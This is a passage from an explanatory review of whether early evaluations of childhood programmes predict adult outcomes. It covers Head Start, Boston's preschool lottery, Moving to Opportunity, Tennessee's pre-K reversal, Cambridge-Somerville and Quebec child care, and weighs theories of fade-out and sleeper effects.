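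Which sibling attends Head Start isn't random, however. Suppose a father loses his job when his younger child is three. That child now qualifies for Head Start, which the older one never did, but has also grown up with less money. Comparing the two would make Head Start look worse than it is. Parents might instead send the child they think will gain most, which could make the program look better than it is. Gibbs (2026) also notes in *Early Learning Across Decades*, a review of 60 years of research on the program, that such estimates rely only on families whose children differ in attendance, and those families may be unusual.

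Attempts to replicate the result have reached different conclusions. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) followed Deming's original cohorts for another decade and found no statistically significant effect on earnings and mixed effects on other adult outcomes. They then made the same sibling comparison for children born later and found that Head Start's effects were mostly negative. With all the cohorts combined, the effects were close to zero. The Hamilton Project also extended Deming's work to more recent cohorts, but reported a slightly larger benefit for them. Because two teams extended the same method and got opposite results, the method provides only weak evidence.

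A study with a different design supports the more hopeful view of Head Start, at least for the program's first years. The program reached different counties at different times, so Martha Bailey, Brenden Timpe and Shuqiao Sun (2021) could compare children who were young enough to attend when it arrived with children who were just too old. Using large-scale census data, they estimated that it raised high school graduation by 2.4 percentage points and college attendance by 5.4 points, though the margin of error on each estimate extends down to about zero.

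These findings do not directly contradict the Impact Study, because the people in Deming's study and the county study attended Head Start well before 2002, and both the program and the alternatives had changed by then. According to Gibbs, the early program often ran for a few hours a week, many of the children had never had a checkup, and about one family in ten had no running water. By 2002, a poor child who did not attend Head Start was more likely to have health care and to find a place in another preschool, so Head Start could have made less difference than before even if the program had improved.

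The children in the Impact Study are now in their late twenties, but its two main reports stop at third grade. *Re-Examining the Head Start Impact Study*, a conference paper from April 2026, reanalyzes the early results, treating each center as a small experiment. Although the average effect had faded, centers with larger effects on cognitive skills at the end of the program tended to keep some of their lead. The slope relating later effects to initial ones was 0.44 after one year and 0.31 after two. For social and emotional skills the slopes were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

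Head Start probably helped poor children get more schooling in its early decades, but nobody has shown whether it still does. Gibbs concludes from the whole literature that short-term test scores are at best a loose guide to the program's long-term effects. Test scores were also a narrow measure of the program, because when the government first invited grant applications, it stressed medical care, cultural activities and self-esteem, and did not mention academic skills.

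### The Boston preschool lottery

Research on Boston's large public preschool program combines a lottery with adult outcomes for the same children, which the Head Start research does not. Gray-Lobe and colleagues studied families who applied for a preschool place for a four-year-old between 1997 and 2003. Parents ranked the programs they wanted. Children with a sibling at the school or a home nearby had priority, and a random number broke ties.

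Of 8,786 applicants, 4,215 had a chance of admission that depended on their lottery number. The researchers compared winners and losers who had faced the same odds, because a family that applies only to popular schools is less likely to win a place and may differ from other families in ways that affect college outcomes.

Some winners didn't take up their place. An offer raised the chance of attending by 65 percentage points and the chance of starting college on time by 5.4 points. If an offer helps only by getting children into the preschool, the effect of attending is:

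effect of attending = 5.4 ÷ 0.65 = 8.3 percentage points

Among children without an offer, 46% started college on time, so the 8.3-point difference is an increase of 18%. The gap narrowed later as more children without an offer enrolled. The effect on ever going to college was 5.4 points, just short of statistical significance at the usual level. College graduation rose by 5.2 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

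A city official would have had almost no early sign of these later benefits. Massachusetts tests its pupils in grades three to eight and again in grade ten, and the preschool children's scores did not differ significantly from the comparison group's in any of those grades, in mathematics or in English. The preschool children were about as likely to repeat a grade or need special education, and they were absent or suspended about as often in middle school. When the first pupils finished middle school, the official would have had nearly a decade of records with no detectable benefit from a program that cost around $13,000 (in 2020 dollars) per full-day place.

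The first clear difference in behavior came in high school. Gray-Lobe and colleagues combined suspensions, truancy, absences and juvenile incarceration into one index, and the preschool children did 0.17 standard deviations better on it. The estimates for the separate measures are much less certain. For example, the estimated fall in incarceration is one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.7% rate among children without an offer. Preschool also raised high school graduation by 6 points and the share of pupils who took the SAT, a college admissions test, by 8.5 points. Parag Pathak, one of the three researchers, told MIT News that behavior is one of many things that influence whether someone goes to college.

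Boys account for much of the benefit. Preschool raised their high school graduation rate by 16 percentage points, while the estimate for girls was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimate from citywide enrollment trends that about a third of the children the program drew in would otherwise have gone to Head Start, and nearly another third to a private preschool. The effect of Boston's preschools compared with no preschool at all could therefore be larger than the measured effect.

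Boston comes closer than the other cases to a strict sleeper effect, because the researchers found no effect on any state test. But the first of those tests came about four years after preschool, and the study has no scores from the preschool year. Other researchers tested later groups of Boston preschoolers, who gained cognitive and noncognitive skills during the year, but whose test-score gains were undetectable by third grade. The earlier children may well have followed the same path, in which case Boston is an example of fade-out followed by adult effects.

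The null test results also don't prove that the effect on academic skills was zero. Gray-Lobe and colleagues could rule out only gains larger than 0.12 SD in mathematics and 0.14 SD in English. Hart and colleagues treat three percentage points of college enrollment as about 0.05 SD, and by that conversion the effect on ever going to college is about 0.09 SD. A steady academic gain of that size could have existed throughout without being statistically significant. The best estimates were lower, at 0.005 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English, so an undetected academic gain probably explains only part of the college result.

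Preschool also changed who the children's classmates were. Many children stayed in the same building for elementary school, and attending preschool raised the share of their kindergarten classmates who had been to a Boston public preschool by 28 percentage points. By fifth grade the difference had fallen to 3 points. List and Uchida's experiment suggests that such classmates can preserve gains, but the Boston researchers could not separate this explanation from others.

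The college result is in line with earlier work. Gray-Lobe and colleagues combined their estimates with those from Perry, three studies of Head Start, and Abecedarian, a small and intensive program in North Carolina. The average gains were 3.8 points for high school graduation and 6.4 points for college, and the differences between studies were no larger than chance could produce. This gives some limited reassurance that the Boston result is not a fluke, but most of the studies are so imprecise that they are consistent with a wide range of effects, and one of the Head Start estimates is Deming's.

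### Moving to Opportunity

Moving to Opportunity was a US housing department experiment with rent vouchers. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled about 4,600 families from public housing in high-poverty parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and a lottery divided them into three groups. One group received a voucher they could use only in neighborhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received an ordinary voucher without that limit, and the third received no new help.

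The early economic results were disappointing. In Boston, Lawrence Katz, Jeffrey Kling and Jeffrey Liebman (2001) found that families with vouchers were safer and their sons had fewer behavior problems, but the parents were no more likely to work and earned no more. Later tests of the children in all five cities showed no significant gains in reading or mathematics. The final official evaluation, in 2011, again found no significant economic effects.

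Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then looked up the children in tax records. Those who had moved to a lower-poverty neighborhood before age 13 were more likely to go to college and less likely to become single parents. In their mid-twenties, those whose families had used the restricted voucher also earned about $3,500 a year more than they otherwise would have, an increase of 31%.

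For children who moved as teenagers, the effects were slightly negative. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving harmed teenagers because they had to change schools and leave friends, and that they had few years left to benefit from the new place. An average over all ages would have hidden most of the younger children's gain.

The timing of the evaluations made this worse. In a family that entered the lottery in 1996, a child who was 15 at the time was 27 by 2008, with earnings that an evaluator could measure, while a child who was five at the time was 17 and probably still in school. The first children to reach the labor market were the ones who had moved too late to gain. A forecast for their younger siblings based on their earnings would have had the wrong sign.

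Splitting a sample by age after the fact can produce differences by chance, but that explanation is less likely here because the gains fell steadily with age at the time of the move. *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility*, a set of slides that covers the same experiment, also describes a study of 5 million people who moved between US counties. Each additional year that children spent in a better area improved their later outcomes. This is consistent with the experiment's results, although the county study had no lottery.

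### Which early measures were blank?

| Program | Early measures with little or no effect | Measures that already showed something | Likely early verdict | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry Preschool | IQ at age 8 | Behavior in the early grades | IQ gain did not last | More schooling, higher earnings, fewer arrests |
| Project STAR (better classrooms) | Test scores in later grades | Kindergarten scores; effort and behavior in grades 4 and 8 | One good year washes out | More college, higher earnings at 25–27 |
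| Head Start | Cognitive and social-emotional skills by grade 3 | Test scores at program end | Waste of public money | More schooling in some studies of earlier cohorts; unknown for the Impact Study's children |
| Boston preschools | State tests in all grades; grade repetition; middle-school discipline | High-school discipline | No effect | College enrollment up 5 to 8 points |
| Moving to Opportunity | Parents' earnings; children's test scores | Safety; boys' behavior in Boston | Safer, but no less poor | Earnings up 31% for those who moved before 13; slightly negative effects for teenagers |

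In the four school and preschool programs, tests in the middle of childhood were the least informative. Perry, STAR and Head Start all had positive results at the end of the program, as did Boston's preschools when researchers tested later groups. An evaluator who stopped there would have come closer to the adult results than one who waited until third grade. Extending an evaluation by a few years can therefore make it less accurate if it still ends in elementary school. Waiting is still usually a sensible precaution, and in Tennessee's prekindergarten trial it revealed harm that had not appeared in the first results.

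Behavior was a better early sign of later benefits than test scores, but not reliable enough to replace them. In Perry and STAR, program children behaved better than their peers even while their gains in test scores or IQ were fading. In Boston, behavior showed no benefit until high school, about ten years after the program, and test scores had shown none by then either. In the Head Start Impact Study, gains in social and emotional skills had faded by third grade along with all the others, and without adult data we can't tell whether that fading correctly predicted a lack of later benefits.

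## When did early results point the wrong way?

When officials expand a program because of good early results, they overpay for a small benefit if the effect fades and make people worse off if it reverses. Reversals are much rarer than fade-out. The best-documented one comes from Tennessee, where children who attended preschool started kindergarten ahead of a comparison group but were behind it by the end of sixth grade.

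### Tennessee's prekindergarten trial

Tennessee's Voluntary Pre-K program gives four-year-olds from low-income families a year of full-day preschool. In 2009 and 2010, 79 program sites that expected more applicants than places let researchers at Vanderbilt University put the applicants in random order. Staff then offered places from the top of each list down. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) used state records to follow 2,990 of these children through sixth grade. The lottery had assigned 1,852 of them to receive an offer and 1,138 to a waiting list.

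*A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Lipsey, Farran and Hofer, 2015) reports the first results, which came from 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing. The program children finished preschool 0.32 SD ahead of the control group on a combined measure of literacy, language and mathematics, and were ahead on all six of the tests that made it up. A few months later their kindergarten teachers, who had no part in running the program, rated them as better prepared, better at classroom work habits and better at getting along with other children. An evaluator who stopped there would have had favorable results from both the tests and the teachers.

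The program children had lost most of their test advantage by the end of kindergarten. Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs* reports that teachers' ratings had reversed by the end of first grade, with the program children now rated weaker in work skills and preparation. These children then scored slightly lower on the researchers' own tests, though most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On the state's tests, which provided scores for more than 80% of the 2,990 children, they were more clearly behind in third grade and further behind in sixth.

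| State test | Effect of an offer (SD) | Effect of attending (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 reading | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Grade 3 mathematics | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Grade 3 science | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Grade 6 English | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Grade 6 mathematics | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Grade 6 science | −0.13 | −0.25 |

The two columns differ because the lottery did not fully determine who attended. About 87% of the children with an offer enrolled, but so did 34% of those on the waiting list, mostly because places opened up later. The offer therefore raised attendance by 53 percentage points. Dividing each effect by 0.53, as in the Boston study, nearly doubles it.

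The children with an offer also got into more trouble at school. By the end of sixth grade, schools had recorded a rule violation for 23% of them and 18.5% of the others. For major offenses, such as fighting or theft, the figures were 13.7% and 10.9%. In sixth grade, 11.7% of the children with an offer were in special education, compared with 8.4% of the others. The two groups were about equally likely to have repeated a grade.

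The early gains and the later losses were measured with different tests and partly on different children, which weakens the comparison. Only about a quarter of parents in the first year, and two-thirds in the second, agreed to the extra testing. Parents in the comparison group agreed less often, so the two tested groups may have been less alike than the full groups formed by the lottery. But a separate study of 155 classrooms, chosen to represent the whole state, also found strong gains at the start of kindergarten. The children who took the early tests later scored below their comparison group in sixth grade as well, by 0.23 SD in mathematics among those who attended. The change from gains to losses therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

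The evidence on behavior is less solid than the evidence on test scores. When Durkin and colleagues used statistical estimates to fill in missing records, the effects on major offenses and special education shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while the test results barely changed. *A Reanalysis of Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, an independent study of the elementary school years by Watts, Duncan and Rivas, found largely no effect on behavior or attendance. Third-grade scores were lower, but generally not significantly so. The evidence that the program did harm therefore comes mainly from the sixth-grade tests.

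### Explanations and objections

Differences in parents' motivation are unlikely to explain this. Dale Farran, one of the trial's leaders, points out in The Hechinger Report's *A state funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects for kids* that every parent in the study had applied.

Better programs elsewhere probably do not explain the comparison children's whole advantage in sixth-grade mathematics. Interviews with parents in the tested group show that 63% of the children who did not attend the state program stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, while about a third went to Head Start, private child care or both. If the children at home did no better than they would have done in the state program, the other programs would have had to beat Tennessee's by about 1 SD to produce the whole gap, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that some four-year-olds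 do better at home than in this kind of preschool. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews policy trials, also raises this possibility.

The same review suggests that preschool led schools to place too many children in special education. Most of the preschool classes are in elementary schools, so staff had an extra year to notice children who were developing slowly. Some of those children might have caught up without help, and the label may have led teachers to expect less of them. These placements could have harmed individual children, but they can't account for much of the average deficit. The offer of preschool put only about three more children in every hundred into special education, and each of them would have had to lose more than 5 SD in mathematics to explain the result.

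Critics have also questioned the program's quality. Steven Barnett, who co-directs the National Institute for Early Education Research at Rutgers University, says in Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* that the state spends about half of what his institute thinks good preschool costs. Durkin and colleagues reply that the program met nine of the institute's ten quality standards at the time, and that its early test gains compared well with those of more than a dozen other state programs. If Tennessee's preschools were bad, the usual early measures did not show it, so officials in other states who rely on those measures can't be sure their own preschools are better.

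Barnett also suggested that elementary schools may be at fault for how they treat children who have been to preschool. According to Durkin and colleagues, the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality. That rules out worse schools as the cause, but an ordinary school could still serve former preschoolers badly, for example by boring them with repeated lessons. In third grade, preschool did have a positive effect for the 12% of children who had both better schools and better teachers. This fits Barnett's suggestion, but researchers picked out that small group afterward, and most other studies have not found that good schools preserve preschool gains.

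Farran blames the teaching. She told Chalkbeat that public preschools concentrate on letters and numbers, teach children in large groups and control their behavior too rigidly. Barnett called this diagnosis "purely speculative". Other children learn the alphabet in kindergarten, which could explain why the program children lost their lead from learning it early, but not why they fell behind.

Durkin and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the deficit. A teacher with 20 four-year-olds has to control them constantly, so the children may get less practice at controlling themselves. Several other studies have found more aggression or impulsiveness among children who spent time in group care. One was of the Abecedarian program, whose participants were more aggressive in the early grades but still did better as adults.

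### Does Tennessee generalize?

The Tennessee study is the only randomized trial of a statewide preschool program, but a lottery in Georgia produced a similar pattern. Education Research Report's *Does universal preschool lead to better academic outcomes?* (2025) describes a study of a large school district in metro Atlanta. Lottery winners who enrolled started kindergarten ahead in mathematics and reading, but their gains tended to fade by the end of that year, and some negative effects on achievement appeared by fourth grade. Children from poorer families seemed to benefit more than others. This makes Tennessee's result more puzzling, because all the children in that trial were poor.

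In Boston, a lottery study of more recent preschoolers by Christina Weiland and colleagues found no effect on third-grade scores. It provides little evidence about preschool itself, because 72% of the comparison children attended another of the city's public preschools. The most encouraging contrast is in Tulsa, where former preschool pupils were 12 percentage points more likely to enroll in college, according to *Universal Pre-K in Tulsa*, a report from the National Association of State Boards of Education. That study had no lottery, so the families of children who did and did not attend may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

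Tennessee has also changed its program since the trial. A 2016 law, prompted in part by the first findings, requires districts to use research-based curricula and coach their teachers. Nobody has run a new lottery to test whether the changes helped.

The children in the Tennessee trial are now old enough to have finished high school. A US government grant that ended in June 2025 paid for researchers to collect their graduation records and college admissions scores. The Institute of Education Sciences' grant page, *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021), lists no publication later than the sixth-grade paper. Boston's earlier preschoolers showed no benefit on any state test but later went to college in greater numbers, so the Tennessee children's low sixth-grade scores do not guarantee worse adult lives.

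### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The misleading early evidence in Tennessee included test scores, but in an older Massachusetts experiment, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, it came from the participants' own opinions. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, designed the study in the 1930s to keep boys from poor neighborhoods out of crime. Psychologists sorted 650 boys into pairs matched on 142 characteristics, from health to home discipline, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the program.

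From 1939, paid counselors visited the program boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their families. The comparison boys received nothing. Wartime shortages forced the project to cut the sample to 253 pairs in 1942, always dropping both boys in a pair.

The first two follow-ups found no statistically significant effect on crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that three years after the program, 96 of the original program boys and 92 of the comparison boys had appeared in court. Eleven years after it, 107 program men and 95 comparison men had been convicted of a serious crime.

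Joan McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) then traced the men into their forties through court, health and death records and questionnaires. About two-thirds of the program men thought the project had helped them, and most remembered their counselors fondly, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). But the program men were more likely than the comparison men to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in low-status jobs and to die before 35. Among men with at least one conviction, those from the program were more likely to have a second.

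The men gave these opinions three decades later, by which time they had seen how their lives turned out, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without a counselor.

McCord proposed that the program had raised expectations that the boys' later lives could not meet. She later favored another explanation, that boys at summer camp taught each other bad behavior. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had gone to camp, but counselors chose who went and may have picked the boys who were already most troubled.

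The harm is less certain than its fame suggests. McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the boys pair by pair, although the project had matched them for that purpose, and she could not find 26 of the men. Her result on repeat offending leaves out every man with no convictions, so it no longer compares the two groups that the coin toss created. Gottfredson pointed out in 2010 that the comparison boys had started with slightly better prospects on 19 of 20 characteristics. McCord did compare the pairs in 1981, with more of the men located, and still reported harm. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane have since reanalyzed the crime data by pairs and examined how far the result depends on the measure of offending.

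In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) searched for the men again when any survivors were between 84 and 92. By then 231 of the program men and 215 of the comparison men had died. The researchers found no significant difference in age at death, cause of death or death before 40, and concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted. But their estimates were still in the direction of harm, with the program men about 18% more likely to die at any given age and a margin of error from 2% less likely to 41% more likely.

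The Cambridge-Somerville study is only moderate evidence that a well-meaning program did lasting harm. It is much stronger evidence that participants' gratitude doesn't show that a program worked, because none of the four follow-ups found a clear overall benefit.

### Quebec's universal child care

In 1997 Quebec began offering child care for five Canadian dollars a day, first to four-year-olds and by 2000 to all children below school age. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan (2008), in *Universal Child Care, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being*, compared changes in Quebec with changes in the rest of Canada over the same years. Many more mothers went to work. But young children in Quebec became more anxious and aggressive relative to children elsewhere, their health and social skills worsened, and their parents reported more hostile parenting.

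In *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (2019), the same three economists followed these children for longer. The behavioral problems had lasted into the school years. As the children grew up, they reported worse health and lower life satisfaction, and had higher crime rates than earlier cohorts would lead us to expect. The increase in crime was mostly among boys. Test scores showed little lasting change.

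An official who judged the policy by enrollment and mothers' employment would have called it a clear success. If Baker and colleagues are right about the later harm, the early measures of the children correctly predicted it. The mistake in Quebec would have been choosing the wrong early measure, whereas Tennessee's officials had reasonable measures of the children and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

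Other economists have qualified the findings. Michael Kottelenberg and Steven Lehrer found that the harm was concentrated among children who entered care very young, and that some children of single parents benefited. Catherine Haeck, Laëtitia Lebihan and Philip Merrigan found that the early harm largely faded as the children grew older. The quality of care may also have mattered. Christa Japel and colleagues rated most of the Quebec child-care settings they visited as only minimally adequate.

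Quebec did not assign child care places by lottery, so all these studies compare Quebec with the other provinces. Any other change that affected the same children, such as the full-day kindergarten Quebec introduced in the same year, would look like an effect of child care. The early harm is fairly well established because several teams have found it in the same surveys. The rise in crime is less certain because it appears many years later and provinces differ in how they police and prosecute young people.

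### School choice: low scores, more graduates

Early results can also understate a program's benefits. In the United States, some programs let families choose a school, through charter schools or through vouchers that pay for private school with public money. Some of these programs have had no effect on test scores, or a negative one, but have still led more pupils to finish high school or go to college (outcomes researchers call attainment).

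In Washington, DC, a lottery decided which applicants were offered vouchers. The official evaluation, led by Patrick Wolf, found no conclusive effect on test scores. But parents reported that 82% of the pupils offered a voucher graduated from high school, compared with 70% of the others. Matthew Chingos of the Urban Institute later found that the offer had no significant effect on college enrollment, so the benefit may have ended at graduation.

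In *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter?* (2018), Collin Hitt, Michael McShane and Patrick Wolf collected studies of more than 20 school-choice programs and found that a program's effect on test scores was a weak guide to its effect on educational attainment. They concluded that officials who close or expand schools based on test scores may be making mistakes.

Michael Petrilli, president of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education policy group that supports school choice, objected that much of the mismatch in the review came from vocational programs and high schools that offer college courses, which aim at graduation or college more than at test scores. He also objected that the review counted two results as agreeing only if they matched in both direction and statistical significance. A program with a small, insignificant gain in scores and a significant gain in graduation would count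 as a mismatch, although both effects are positive.

Petrilli's second objection is strong because small studies often miss real effects. It weakens the claim that test scores and attainment are unrelated, but it doesn't explain cases where scores clearly fell.

Early test scores pointed the wrong way for Ohio's EdChoice program, which gives vouchers to pupils from public schools with poor ratings. In 2016 David Figlio and Krzysztof Karbownik found that pupils who used the vouchers did worse on state tests than similar pupils who stayed in public school, especially in mathematics. In 2025 they and Matthew Chingos reported that 64% of voucher users had enrolled in college, compared with 48% of similar public school pupils, and that 23% had earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 15%.

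These gaps are large, but neither EdChoice comparison used a lottery. The researchers matched pupils on earlier test scores and background, which can't capture how determined a family is to get a child into college. The test-score study also focused on pupils whose public schools had barely qualified for the program, so the two results cover partly different children. Still, family ambition should have raised test scores too, so it can't easily explain both findings. Private schools may spend less time preparing pupils for the state's tests and more on getting them into college.

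Elsewhere, low scores have accurately predicted worse outcomes later. Will Dobbie and Roland Fryer studied charter schools in Texas and grouped them by teaching style. Strict "No Excuses" schools raised test scores and enrollment at four-year colleges but had little effect on earnings. The other charter schools lowered test scores, college enrollment and earnings.

### How common are reversals?

Cambridge-Somerville and Tennessee are famous because their results were unexpected, so a list of well-known cases will exaggerate how often program effects reverse. In larger collections of trials, the average program keeps a small positive effect. The 87 trials pooled by Watts and colleagues had positive average effects at every follow-up, and Hart and colleagues found a slightly positive average effect in adulthood. Some programs may do harm even when the average effect is positive, but in the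 Building Blocks trials even the sites where program children had started out behind tended to recover.

Counting negative follow-up results would also exaggerate the problem. Suppose a program has a true lasting effect of 0.05 SD. In studies where an effect must reach 0.21 SD to be significant, which is typical of Hart and colleagues' collection, about one estimate in three would be negative by chance alone, and fewer than one in a hundred would be significantly negative. A single slightly negative follow-up is therefore very weak evidence of harm, but Tennessee's three significant deficits in sixth grade are hard to attribute to chance.

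Reversals may also go unreported. In a comment published by Straight Talk on Evidence, Farran and Mark Lipsey say that colleagues and the press welcomed their early findings, but that they struggled to publish the third-grade results. Some of the journal's reviewers had already attacked the findings in public and repeated those criticisms word for word in their reviews. Researchers with less striking evidence of harm might have given up trying to publish.

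Of the five lottery studies of large public preschool programs, Tennessee's found clear harm in later grades and metro Atlanta's found some. The national Head Start study and the two Boston studies found no clear effect on test scores by third grade, though one of the Boston studies later found benefits in adulthood. Five studies are too few to give a reliable rate of harm. An official with a good posttest result should mainly expect the gain to shrink, but the chance of later harm in public preschool is high enough to justify paying for a follow-up.

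## Are sleeper effects real?

Some childhood programs seem to help people as adults after early gains in test scores have faded. There is much less evidence that effects often disappear and then come back, as the term "sleeper effect" suggests. Across the 29 programs that Hart and colleagues pooled, average effects shrank after the programs ended and did not rebound in adulthood. Participants were slightly better off as adults, by about as much as they had been a year or two after the program.

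Researchers disagree about where the late benefits come from, and the answer affects what an early evaluation should measure. Evaluators should test persistence if a program works by making children more persistent, but school records would be more useful if it works by getting them into better schools. If some famous results are partly luck, no early measure could have fully predicted them.

### Lasting gains in self-control and persistence

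James Heckman's explanation is that programs such as Perry Preschool improve children's character more than their intelligence, and that the gains in character last. He told The American Prospect that achievement tests partly measure traits such as conscientiousness and self-control, so Perry children with ordinary IQs could still score higher because they were learning more in school. If Heckman is right, the benefit was present from the start, but evaluators were measuring the wrong skill.

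Heckman and the economist Flavio Cunha set out the theory behind this, known as "skills beget skills", in 2007. A child who can concentrate learns more from each lesson, and that learning makes the next lesson easier. An early advantage in one skill can then spread to others and grow.

*The Health Effects of Two Influential Early Childhood Interventions* (2017), by Gabriella Conti, Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, offers some support for sleeper effects. It finds that improved childhood traits played a significant role in making people who had attended Perry or Abecedarian healthier as adults, beyond the effect of higher adult income and status.

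This kind of study, called a mediation analysis, estimates how much the program changed a trait and how strongly the trait is associated with the adult outcome, then multiplies the two. Suppose a program raises self-control by 0.30 SD, and each extra SD of childhood self-control goes with 0.20 SD better adult health. Self-control then accounts for 0.06 SD of the program's effect on health. Random assignment supports only the estimate of the program's effect on self-control. Self-control itself was not randomly assigned, so children who had more of it may have been healthier for other reasons.

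According to Education Next, other teams, led by Sneha Elango and Remy Pages, found that behavior problems, attention to tasks, IQ and early test scores together fell far short of explaining the adult effects of Perry and similar programs. Some economists call the unexplained remainder "social policy dark matter".

Heckman's explanation also requires noncognitive gains to last, and in most trials they don't. In the trials pooled in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, these gains faded about as fast as cognitive gains of the same size. Among the 29 programs with adult follow-ups, those with larger social-emotional effects at posttest did not have larger adult effects. Cognitive effects predicted adult effects better, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

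Heckman could reply that questionnaires about children's behavior are crude and might miss a real, lasting change. That is possible, but his explanation would then depend on traits that nobody has managed to measure, which makes it very hard to test.

### A brief gain that opens a door

A gain might not need to last if it comes at the right moment. In 1988 the psychologist Martin Woodhead compared early programs to a relay race, in which a gain in one skill leads to another gain and then fades. For example, a preschool might raise a child's test scores only until age seven. If schools decide during those years which children need special education or should repeat a grade, the child may avoid a placement that would have changed the rest of their schooling.

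Bailey and others call a similar idea "foot in the door". Hart and colleagues illustrate it with the Knowledge Is Power Program (KIPP), a network of charter schools. A KIPP middle school tries to raise pupils' achievement so that they can get into a strong high school. Once they are in, it may not matter if the original gain fades, because the high school continues the work. The example gives the idea little support, though, because KIPP's average effects in Hart and colleagues' data were close to zero both at posttest and in adulthood.

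The best evidence for this account comes from school records. Dana McCoy and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts of Early Childhood Education on Medium- and Long-Term Educational Outcomes*, pooled 22 studies of early education published since 1960. Children who attended were 8.1 percentage points less likely to be in special education, 8.3 points less likely to repeat a grade, and 11.4 points more likely to finish high school. We would expect these results if preschool helps children overcome early difficulties in school and the benefit lasts through graduation.

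11.4 points is probably too high a forecast for a new program. Some of the 22 studies did not assign children at random, so differences between families may account for part of the gap. The graduation effect was 0.24 SD, while the 12 programs in Hart and colleagues' randomized collection that measured high school completion averaged 0.11 SD. Gray-Lobe and colleagues' combined estimate for preschool was only 3.8 points.

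Individual programs don't all fit the relay account either. Boston's preschools raised college enrollment without changing how many children repeated a grade or needed special education, so if they gave children later opportunities, they did it some other way. Tennessee's program seems to have put more children into special education, so an early program can also reduce later opportunities.

Still, this explanation is the easiest to check, because schools already record who repeats a grade and who gets into which school, and researchers can look for an effect when the decision is made.

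### Many small effects that sustain one another

Drew Bailey, Tyler Watts, Emma Hart and others doubt that any single skill or event accounts for the benefit. Their Large Interconnected Network Theory (LINT) assumes that a program affects many parts of a child's life. A phonics course might teach letter sounds and also make a child like reading, do better in other subjects and get on better with the teacher. Each effect would fade on its own, but each also slightly strengthens the others.

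The table below shows how this could work with four skills. The program initially raises one by 0.40 SD and leaves the other three unchanged. In every round, each skill keeps 50% of its own effect and gains 10% of the effect on each of the others. Both rates come from a simulation by Hart and colleagues, but the starting effect is invented.

| Round | Targeted skill (SD) | Each of the other three (SD) | Average of all four (SD) |
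|---|---|---|---|
| Program end | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who tested only the targeted skill would report that more than 80% of the effect had faded. Across all four skills, about half of the effect remains, but the effect on each skill is too small for a typical study to detect. The effects on the four skills also become more similar. If the theory is right, it will be hard to say in advance that a gain in one kind of skill will do more for adult life than an equal gain in another.

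The weak point is that the prediction for adulthood depends heavily on rates that nobody has measured well. At the rates assumed here, the average falls by a fifth each round. If each round lasted a year, the 0.10 SD effect would shrink to about 0.004 SD after 14 years, the average wait for adult outcomes in Hart and colleagues' collection. But if each skill passed on 16% instead of 10%, about three-quarters of the effect would remain.

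In Hart and colleagues' simulation, the adult effect was 0.02 to 0.05 SD, close to the 0.04 SD average in their data. This match is mildly encouraging, and *Understanding Child Skill Development by Examining Longitudinal Educational Intervention Impacts* (Hart, 2025) describes the support for the theory as promising. But the researchers chose the simulation's rates themselves and had not set out to test the theory. A forecast registered before the adult data came in would be much better evidence.

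### Small samples and many outcomes

Skeptics argue that the most famous late effects come from small experiments in which researchers measured many outcomes.

If a program has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still come out significant one time in 20. With 40 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%, and the early preschool experiments measured hundreds. Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With Perry's 123 children, an estimated effect has to be about 0.35 SD to be significant, so a true effect of 0.10 SD would reach significance only if chance made the estimate more than three times as large as the true effect.

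In *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Preschool* (2006), the economist Michael Anderson reanalyzed Perry, Abecedarian and the Early Training Project, a Tennessee program of the early 1960s. He selected more than 40 important outcomes, such as arrests, earnings and graduation, and combined them into one index each for childhood, the teenage years and adulthood. This left nine tests for each sex, three for each program, and he used a stricter threshold for significance to account for all nine. Because the usual formulas may fail in small samples, he had a computer randomly reassign the children to groups 10,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one.

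Anderson found that girls benefited substantially in both the short and the long run, particularly in their education, but that boys had no significant long-term benefit. According to Hart and colleagues, Anderson also found only weak support for the fall in crime among boys in the Perry program, although other researchers credit that result with much of the program's value to the public.

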